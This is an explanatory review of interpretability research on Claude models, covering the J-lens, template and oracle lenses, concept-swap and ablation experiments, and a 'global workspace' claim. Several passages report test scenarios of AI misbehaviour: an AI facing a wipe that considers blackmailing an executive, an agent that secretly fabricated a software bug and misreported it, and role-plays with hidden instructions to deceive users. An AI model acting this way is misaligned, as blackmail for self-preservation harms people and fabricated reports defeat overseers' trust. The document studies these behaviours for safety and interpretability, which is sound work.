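The J-lens and the logit lens can show a word only if it is a single token. In one test scenario, an AI system reads that it is due to be wiped and considers blackmailing an executive. Gurnee and colleagues found "black" and "ext" near the top of the J-lens readout but not "blackmail", which is more than one token. A reader who didn't know the scenario might well think "black" meant the colour.

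Creating J-lens vectors for words of more than one token isn't straightforward. A J-lens vector is computed from an activation's effect on one token's score, but the score of "mail" as part of "blackmail" depends on the model having already written "black". One would have to generate the beginning of the word before measuring the effect on the rest.

The template lens avoids this problem by using examples. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear and never using it. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position. The template for word w at layer l is

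t_w(l) = (Σ_l + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(l) − μ(l))

Here μ_w is the average for that word's passages, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot anyway. Suppose the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by 2 in each of two independent coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.5. Ignoring λ, the template is (0.5, 4). The second entry is larger because a difference of 2 is more distinctive in a coordinate that varies less.

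The templates contain no derivatives, but a result called Stein's lemma connects them to the J-lens. For activations x with a Gaussian distribution and a smooth function g,

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g be the probability that the model continues with w. The left side is the average direction in which small changes make w more probable, which is close to the definition of a J-lens vector. If g is near 1 on passages that lead to w and near 0 on the rest, the average on the right is proportional to μ_w − μ, and the right side is the template up to a constant factor. Yan and colleagues use the same lemma to prove that the average Jacobian equals a regression slope, so the same doubts about Gaussian activations and the influence of the surrounding text apply here.

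On the blackmail scenario, the template lens returned "blackmail" itself. It could also be used to swap longer names. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single tokens but much worse on longer words, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same pattern. Neither lens was consistently better for single tokens. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping on these questions,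 but better at reading and worse at swapping on an earlier set.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concept, presumably because it too learns what predicts the output instead of measuring a causal effect. A few words keep appearing where they make no sense, and the researchers removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the word the model was about to write only 67 per cent of the time. The vocabulary has to be fixed in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, or several million for the whole list.

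### From words to phrases

There are too many possible phrases to prepare a template for each, so the oracle lens uses two additional trained models, which Gurnee and colleagues built for Haiku 4.5. One, the reconstructor, learns to estimate the template for any phrase. The other, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes a list of phrases, such as ten phrases of four tokens each. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a non-negative combination of the phrases' templates comes close to the original activation.

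In the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". For a piece of faulty code, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug in a way that separate words could not. After training, the phrases explained on average 31 per cent of the whitened variance in new activations, leaving more than two thirds unexplained by either phrases or words. Whitening puts all directions on the same scale, so this is not the same as explaining 31 per cent of an activation's squared length.

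The oracle lens resembles the natural language autoencoder, which also rebuilds an activation from a description. In an autoencoder, the describing and rebuilding models are trained together and can come to rely on false details. The oracle lens keeps its reconstructor fixed while the oracle is trained, and allows only sums of templates as reconstructions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect fewer invented details but a less accurate reconstruction. The phrases still depend on the templates and share their faults.

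At most positions, the phrases were plausible continuations of the text. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, they often read like comments on the situation. For example, at the time stamp of the email announcing the AI system's wipe, one phrase described the wipe as equivalent to "my own deletion", while the model's actual continuations just gave a time, such as "2 hours ago". Gurnee and colleagues think the difference between boundaries and other positions must come from the activations, because the reward treats all positions the same. But the reconstructor learned from phrases in the assistant's replies, where first-person comments are common, so those phrases may have influenced the wording even if the activation does concern deletion.

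### What a list of words leaves out

A readout lists words without showing how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". The list would look the same whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or a spider with some legs missing and eight flies, though a reader will assume the former. Similarly, a list of "Mars", "Neptune", "red" and "blue" doesn't show which planet has which colour. The model must keep track of such connections somehow, but the lens can't show them.

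In a long addition, for example, the number one can be a digit of the answer, a carry into a column or a carry out of it, and a lens would return "one" for all three. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) trained a separate probe for each role in each column and recovered carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, which shows that a state can contain information about specific roles. But replacing the activations at one layer with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 tests, so the probes don't establish how the model uses the carries.

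The words listed also depend on the selection method. The usual readout scores each word separately by how well its vector matches the activation, then ranks the words by score. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes look instead for a small set of J-lens vectors whose weighted sum approximates the activation. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) and the vectors for "Mars" and "planet" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The usual readout scores them 2 and 1.6, so both words rank high. The second method gives "planet" a coefficient of zero because twice the "Mars" vector already equals the activation.

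*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the two methods by following known concepts. A concept's rank in the readout correlated only 0.24 with its coefficient, which was exactly zero in 90.9 per cent of activations. A high-ranking word is therefore often not needed to rebuild the state, and studies that use different methods may disagree about which concepts are present.

Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues find this unusual in the middle layers but have not measured how often it happens. The cause could be noise from the averaging, a concept without a single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. The J-lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. Either these early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they hold such content in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate. If the R-lens or a similar method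 found words there, and swapping them changed the model's answers, the second explanation would be right.

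## Changing the words: tests of whether the model uses what the lens reads

A J-lens readout can contain "spider" even if no later layer uses the concept. To test whether one does, Gurnee and colleagues replace the concept with another in the activation and run the remaining layers. If the model is computing how many legs a spider has, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six. These swaps are the main evidence that the model uses the words in a readout in its computation, and they work better along J-lens vectors than along those of the older lenses.

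### Exchanging two coordinates

A swap needs the J-lens vectors of two concepts at the same layer: v_s for the source, the concept to take out, and v_t for the target, the concept to put in. It has three steps:

1. Find the two numbers, or coordinates, for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation h.
2. Exchange the two coordinates.
3. Add the resulting difference to h.

In matrix form, with v_s and v_t as the columns of V, this is

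c = V†h

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V†, the pseudoinverse of V, solves the fitting problem in the first step, and σ swaps the two entries of c.

The fit matters because related concepts have overlapping vectors. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The inner products are 3.6 for "spider" and 2.8 for "ant", which makes the activation look almost as much about ants as about spiders. But its first two numbers match 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector, so the coordinates are 3 and 1. After the exchange they are 1 and 3, and the activation becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5). The 5 stays the same because both vectors have 0 in the third position.

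The researchers usually swap the coordinates at every position and throughout a band of middle layers, clamping them so that later layers can't restore the old values. Sometimes they also double the change, which in the example would take the coordinates from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5. This is no longer a true exchange, since the spider coordinate becomes negative and the ant coordinate is larger than the spider coordinate was originally.

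### A spider, a rhyme and an antonym

The first prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the readouts from the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Simply damaging the activation might also stop the model from answering 8, but there would be no particular reason for the new answer to be 6.

The second case was a rhyming couplet. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. Earlier research on future tokens had lacked this kind of evidence for planning. But "morning" often goes with "light", so the swap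 may have promoted "morning" by association alone. Making the same swap in prose, where the model has no rhyme to prepare for, would help to distinguish planning from association.

In the third case, the prompt asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). The readouts from the middle layers included the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). Wendler and colleagues had only read English words in Llama-2's middle layers, whereas this test changed the directions for English words and altered a Chinese answer. This doesn't show that the model translates from English. The directions for "long" and 长 may overlap because both words express the same concept, as "flower" and 花 did in the earlier example.

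In a fourth case, the model had to choose between A and B. The prompt listed past choices, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. At the final full stop, "repeat" was stronger in the readout after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, although the prompt named both strategies. Swapping the two groups of words reversed the model's choice in both directions.

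### Fifty questions and sixteen functions

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 50 two-step questions with known intermediate concepts. They replaced each concept with another chosen at random from the same category, and counted a success only if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top choice. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

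Despite these figures, the vector for "ant" might still favour "6" whatever the question. As with Mars and its moons, one can check this by asking different questions about the same concept. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, its language and its continent. The same swap gave the correct answer for China each time. A vector that promoted only one associated word could not have produced all these answers.

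The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members, which gave twelve ordered pairs to swap, and was tested with four functions, such as naming a country's capital. Across all sixteen functions, that made 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 trials (40 per cent) at normal strength and 101 (53 per cent) at double strength.

Most failures occurred where the source concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the unaltered activations and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The formula suggests why, since exchanging coordinates of 0.1 and 0 hardly changes the activation. A failed swap of this kind is therefore little evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The model may compute with small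 numbers in a way the J-lens can't capture, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for "three" or "four".

*MicroLens* clarifies such failures by comparing each swap with a more drastic edit. The study changed one activation at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, removing its component along the old word's direction and adding twice as much along the new word's. This swap produced the new answer for 73 per cent of pairs when the task was to name a country's capital, and 45 per cent when it was to name the company behind a product. For antonyms and English–French translation, the rate was at most 7 per cent. Copying the entire activation from a prompt that contained the new word worked 80 to 88 per cent of the time on those two tasks. The activation must therefore have held the necessary information in a form that the swap did not change.

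The study attributes the difference to averaging over contexts. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, and the J-lens ranked it first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards. Many of the other words have several meanings ("flat" has 24 dictionary senses), and at layer 4 the lens ranked them only about 200th at their own tokens. It identified them at later layers, once the context had settled the meaning. But from about layer 21, later positions had already copied the information they needed, so editing the original word no longer affected the answer. Only one swap worked among 100 antonym pairs. Replacing "undue" with "rural" changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20.

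This doesn't contradict the Chinese antonym case in Claude, because *MicroLens* replaced the word in the question, while the swap in Claude replaced the concept of the answer ("big").

### Whether the answer comes with the concept

Even when an intervention on the intermediate concept changes the answer, the two may be so closely related in some models that changing one directly changes the other, with no further step of reasoning.

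Suppose the vectors for "France" and "Japan" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third number records that the question asks for a capital. "Paris" could then be (1, 0, 1) and "Tokyo" (0, 1, 1). A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might produce the activation (1, 0, 1), which gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "Tokyo" a score of 1. Replacing the France vector with the Japan vector changes the activation to (0, 1, 1), which reverses the scores. The answer is now correct for Japan, although no layer has looked up its capital. If each kind of question added its own direction, the same swap would also work for languages and continents, so the test with sixteen functions can't rule out this explanation.

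Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the France swap worked only because the vector for France also carried Paris. If so, swapping the intermediate concept (the country) and swapping the answer (the capital) should begin to take effect at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the country swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. So at some layers, changing the country was more effective than changing the capital, even though the capital was the word the model had to output.

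Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered this good evidence against the simpler explanation in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a J-lens built from 25 passages. The swaps on two-step questions at first seemed to have a weak but real effect, but a closer look showed that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that are related by simple addition. If so, the experiment didn't really test two-step reasoning, and the result from Claude still hasn't been replicated on Qwen.

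The other results on Qwen were also mixed. The multilingual swaps replicated, as did the reading of English words for the intermediate concept. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, which Nanda's commentary attributes to possible mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. The Qwen results therefore don't support the rhyme case, whose interpretation is already uncertain.

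Activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens, provides a further check on Claude's arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readouts at the last position showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. On a layer scale from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top rank at about layer 71, and 42 did so about eight layers later. Gurnee and colleagues then found by patching that the same depths mattered causally. An accident of how the J-lens vectors point could not easily produce this match.

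### A small part with most of the effect

A model's representation of a concept may be much richer than one J-lens vector. To find out how much of that representation matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for each intermediate concept. The probe for China was the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, minus the average over all the intermediate concepts. This procedure doesn't use the lens, so the probe didn't have to align with the J-lens vector for China.

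The researchers split each probe into its component in J-space and the remainder. The J-space component is the closest approximation to the probe by a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and it typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part on 90 two-step questions.

An earlier, similar experiment tested verbal report. The model had to think of something in a given category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" just before the model answered made it say "Rugby". For this task, the researchers built each concept's vector from the model's activation after "Tell me about {concept}". The vector's J-space part, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, contained 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. A trial counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

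| What the researchers swapped | Two-step question: new answer ranks first | Verbal report: new item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% | 0% |

The last row tests whether the remainder acts indirectly, with later layers detecting the new concept in it and writing that concept back into J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder had almost no effect. However, this control also keeps the old concept in J-space. If France were swapped into the remainder on a question about China, the J-lens coordinates would still indicate China in every layer. The 6 per cent therefore shows that J-space has more influence than the remainder when the two indicate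 different concepts. The remainder might have more effect if J-space indicated neither concept.

Some link between J-lens vectors and verbal report also follows from how the vectors are defined. The vector for "Rugby" is by definition a direction that generally makes the model more likely to say "Rugby", so it would be surprising if adding it before the model names a sport had no such effect. The contrast between 59 and 5 per cent also follows partly from the definition, because the remainder excludes the directions that favour saying such words.

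The two-step results are less circular because the definition of the vector for "ant" refers to the word "ant" and doesn't require the model to answer 6. The same is true of swaps that leave a task, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, unchanged.

A second experiment on report also goes beyond the definition. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, asked what it detected, and started its reply with a claim that it had found one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-lens readout at a comma in the user's message. When the researchers added other J-lens vectors to the activations on that message, the model named the added concept in most trials. For example, it reported lightning when they added the vector for "lightning". It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector's effect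 depended on whether the model was at the point in the sentence where a report belonged. The J-space part of a concept produced such reports nearly as often as the pure J-lens vectors, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength.

This does not yet show that the model can observe its own thoughts. The reply already contained the claim that there was a thought, and only a noun could complete it. A vector that makes the model more likely to say "lightning" in any context would supply that noun.

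### Two routes to the same answer

A successful swap shows what later layers do with a concept once it is in place, but not how the model reaches its answer without intervention. The model may have memorised that the animal that spins webs has eight legs, and also be able to look up the number of legs for whichever animal its activation represents. The memorised link would still favour 8 after the swap. If the answer then changes to 6, this shows that the lookup exists and can outweigh the memorised link, but not which of them normally produces the answer.

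*MicroLens* contains an example of this problem. It asked Gemma for the capital of the American state or the country containing a given city. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the J-lens showed "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and later, at the last word of the prompt, first "Texas" and then "Austin". At that last word, the state became readable before the capital in 92 per cent of the American questions, as one would expect of two-step reasoning. But in 77 per cent of the country questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, as one would expect if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city.

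Swapping in a different state at the city's position produced that state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, and swapping in a different country produced that country's capital in 98 per cent. Random edits of the same size never produced the new capital. Even if the model normally answers the country questions from memory, it can use a different country when the researchers supply one. The high success rate therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the answers, and the order in which words become readable is only weak evidence that it did. The swaps also added four times as much of the new concept as they removed of the old, which would make a memorised answer easier to override.

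Anthropic says in a summary of its research that J-space patterns causally mediate the model's performance on reasoning tasks. To establish this for a particular question, one would also need to show that the model's answer gets worse when the concept is removed. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test by suppressing intermediate concepts in Llama-2. Even this kind of test would be inconclusive if other components compensated for the loss.

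Swaps can, however, show which of several readable copies of a word matters, when the grid of words alone gives no reason to prefer one. "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last word. Swapping it for "California" at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento", while the same swap at the last word made Gemma answer "California". Across all pairs, swaps at the last word gave the correct new capital at most 8 per cent of the time for states and 22 per cent for countries. The study also copied whole activations from a question about Oakland. Copying the one at the city's position changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the one at the last word changed it only from layer 25. By the time "Texas" was readable at the last word, the model seems to have been using the copy at "Dallas" to find the capital.

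Swapping the city, Dallas for Oakland, was less effective (65 per cent) than swapping the state (92 per cent). This supports the view that later layers read the state from the city's position and rely less on the city itself.

Interventions gave less encouraging results in another open model, Minerva-7B. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined cases in which the model knew a fact but went along with a question that presupposed something false. It reports that the J-lens revealed more of the suppressed words than the logit lens at every depth, for example 25 against 21 between 61 and 94 per cent of the way through the model. However, erasing the direction of the false answer made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the automatic judgement of whether an intervention had worked was unreliable. The paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading. The sample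 was small, and 18 of the 25 prompts shared one kind of framing.

Nanda's commentary gives a general reason for such trouble. A J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. A reader can tolerate some error in a ranked list, but ablating along an inexact vector removes only part of the concept. Strengthening the ablation to remove the rest also adds more of the error, which may disturb something unrelated.

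Architecture may matter as well. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) ran a set of J-lens tests on Ouro, a family of open models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In its test of whether a prompt can bring a concept into the readout, the requested concepts ranked no better than matched alternatives, and asking for them made no difference.

### Training what the model would say

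If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to produce words, then training it on what to say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

They took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model work on each, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something wrong, and in others it was in a position to. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of a few paragraphs applying them to the task. They then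 deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them. They computed the training loss only on the reflection, so the model was never directly trained to behave differently in the task itself.

The main test used 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report without being invited to reflect. Another language model graded each report from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07.

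Training also changed the J-lens readouts. Over the last 30 positions of the prompt, before the model had written anything, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent. The researchers collected 176 such words and ablated their J-lens vectors in the middle layers. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, which undid most of the improvement. The untrained model stayed at 0.25 under the same ablation, so the ablation didn't simply make any model less honest.

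That control makes the ablation the most informative part of the experiment. On almost any theory of how language models work, training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest, so the improvement alone could have many causes. Nanda makes a similar point in his commentary and considers the experiment only slight evidence for the J-lens account. The ablation ties the change in behaviour to particular directions, but the researchers chose those directions partly by their meaning, from a list of words about ethics and reflection. Removing an equal number of other directions that training had strengthened would show whether the directions for those words mattered more.

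A second benchmark gave less clear results. It consisted of 100 role-plays in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive the user, for instance by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's to 0.48. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the benefit of training remained after the ablation.

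## Computations that bypass the readable words, and the claim of a global workspace

Some of the benefit of reflection training survived the ablation, and it may have come from parts of the activation that the J-lens doesn't read. Gurnee and colleagues looked more directly for computations that bypass the readable words. They gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that require the same piece of information and tested which tasks depend on the word for it. They argue from the results that the J-space resembles the "global workspace" that an influential neuroscience theory places at the centre of conscious thought.

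### The same information in different tasks

The first experiment used eight short prose passages, each in a language that the passage never named. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the language changed partway through. At every token of the question, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with that of another. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the results were:

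| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The other passages gave the same pattern. Answers that named the language or reasoned from it changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while answers in the other two tasks hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so no one could have told from the readouts alone which tasks depended on it.

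However, the swap left the passage's own activations intact. A model continuing a Spanish text can draw on the passage's vocabulary and grammar through attention, and each Spanish word it writes is further evidence of the language. The model may have kept writing in Spanish only because it had so many sources to draw on. But the same sources were available when it had to name the language, and its answer still followed the altered word.

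In a second experiment, information about line length was sometimes missing from the readouts altogether. A model needs this information to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued eleven such passages, it broke the lines at about the right column, but almost no numbers appeared in the readouts. When asked how long a line was in one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. Numbers appeared at even more positions when it had to give only the first letter of the number.

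The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The direct answer changed from "46" to "65", close to the 66 that an exact swap would give, and the first letter changed from F to S. The line breaks didn't move, but this is weak evidence by itself because the readouts contained almost no numbers to swap. The model had wrapped its lines correctly even though those numbers were missing, which is stronger evidence. It must have represented line length in a form that the J-lens doesn't translate, and produced a readable version only when a question required one.

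A grammar test gave similar results. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When it had to name the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same passage.

A word can also enter the readout while the rest of the representation changes little. The researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose in the readout, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed near its baseline. Across four such properties, the instruction moved the probes by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples moved them by three to six.

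Some steps of a calculation can be readable while others are not. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made the answer 133 much more likely (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 more likely (63 + 7). The later steps therefore operate on the readable numbers. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Another possible explanation, as with the failed swaps of number words, is that the J-lens vectors don't match the model's own directions.

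The effect of ablation also depends on its depth. In one test, the model read 63 sentences that each implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was told either to name the concept or to name something else. Ablating the "France" vector between 38 and 54 per cent of the way through the network left the model able to name France. But across the sentences, ablating the implied concept's vector at this depth made the model about five times as likely to name the concept when told to avoid it. Ablation between 75 and 92 per cent made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. The model seems to use the earlier representation to avoid saying the word and the later one to say it.

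### Removing the ten strongest words

To find out how much of the model's ability depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues ablated it more broadly. At each position in a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left the components for the unaltered model's ten most likely next tokens in place, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from writing its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

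Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to almost zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the original prediction often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model's continuation was still fluent but more generic.

The researchers then tested fourteen tasks:

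| Effect of heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
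| Much more harm to direct answers than to written-out reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), in both forms |

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to where the model stores intermediate values. A model that works through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in writing puts "21" into the text, where later positions can retrieve it through attention, so each step needs only one operation. A model that answers immediately must carry 21 and 42 in its activations, where the ablation can remove them.

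The ablation procedure itself may widen this gap. When a model is about to write "21", that token is among its most likely outputs, so the ablation does not remove it. When the model answers directly, "21" is an unlikely output, so the ablation can remove it.

The researchers describe the surviving tasks as shallow classification, comparison or recall, and the others as requiring the model to recall or generate content it has inferred. But the two groups also differ in format. The answers to the five surviving tasks are one of a few options or labels, or a stretch of the given text, while the seven tasks that suffered most require the model to answer in its own words. Ablating directions that favour particular words could harm those seven even if they involved no complex reasoning.

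The results on trivia questions fit poorly with Anthropic's summary of the research, which lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The summary reports that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space, but performance also collapsed on trivia questions, many of which ask for simple facts. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions held up. Testing two-step questions in multiple-choice form would help separate the effects of format and reasoning.

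The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. The language and line-length experiments avoid this problem better than the fourteen tasks do, because the researchers could distinguish using a piece of information from reporting it before they saw any results.

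### How large the J-space is

The J-space has an exact definition. For J-lens vectors v_1 to v_n at one layer and a limit k, it is the set of all points

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

where no coefficient is negative and at most k of them are above zero. A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so without the limit these vectors could typically combine to give any activation at all.

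The toy model shows the effect of the limit k. Its J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "Mars", (−1, 0) for "red" and (1, −1) for "the". If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The J-space component of the activation (2, 1) is the nearest point on those rays, (0, 1), and the remainder is (2, 0). If k is 2, the J-space includes every point in the plane. For example, (2, 1) is three times "Mars" plus twice "the".

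(The paper's formal appendix is slightly inconsistent here. It describes non-negative combinations, but its formula also allows negative ones. With k at 1, the formula would approximate (2, 1) by −2 times "red", which the definition rules out.)

To choose k for real activations, the researchers added J-lens vectors to the approximation of each activation until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median k was about 25. Together, these vectors accounted for at most 10 per cent of the activations' variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. This small share makes the earlier experiments with split probes notable, because the J-space part carried most of the causal effect there.

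The rest of an activation contains a lot of routine information. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into about a million features, and measured how strongly each one pointed towards a few words. After they excluded features that only promote the next token, at most about 15 per cent belonged to the J-space at any layer. Features outside it tracked things like the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

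Several vectors can express one idea, so twenty-five vectors represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas. The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words shared a category, almost the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. "Shark" alone brought up "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list changed from animals to colours, one colour word displaced most of the animals.

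These counts use each word's rank, while the figure of 25 depends on which vectors help to rebuild the activation. The two aren't interchangeable, but the J-space is small by either measure.

The limit also depends on the task. While copying a sentence, the model could keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in the readout, and the two appeared at the same positions about as often as chance predicted. When an arithmetic problem replaced the animals, its answer and the fruits shared a position in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent in a control. The answer appeared near the top of the readout in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when arithmetic was the only extra task.

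### The empty early layers

The J-space is defined at every layer, but its words are meaningful only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues chose these boundaries by looking at where several statistics change. Before the first boundary, the J-lens almost never predicts the next token, and few tokens have scores that stand out. The top word persists from one position to the next no more often than chance, and the J-lens vectors occupy only a small part of the available dimensions. All these measures rise at about the same depth. In the last few layers, the lens becomes much better at predicting the next token and its words stop persisting.

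These statistics can't show whether the early layers are empty, because all of them come from the J-lens. The model may need the first third of its layers to process words and syntax before it represents anything it could report. Or the content may already be there, but its effects cancel out in the average Jacobian, which at this depth has to summarise almost the whole network.

Some results suggest that the lens is at least partly responsible. In the *MicroLens* tests on Gemma, the lens could read country names from the first layer. In Claude, clear country names also appeared in the readout somewhat before the 38 per cent mark, though ambiguous mixtures of two names did not. The lens can therefore read some early content, perhaps mainly content whose effect is similar in every text.

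The boundary isn't purely an artefact, though. Without using a lens, the researchers measured how selectively the output directions of feed-forward neurons connect to attention weights. This selectivity rises for a short stretch around the same depth, which is evidence that the model processes information differently there, but it doesn't rule out reportable content in earlier layers.

### Why the researchers call it a workspace

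Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, credit Bernard Baars with the theory behind the comparison. Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work quickly and largely in isolation. A global workspace lets them share information by selecting one item at a time and broadcasting it to all of them, so that the person can talk about it, remember it or apply it to a new problem. Everything outside the workspace remains unconscious. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that networks of neurons with long-range connections carry out the broadcast.

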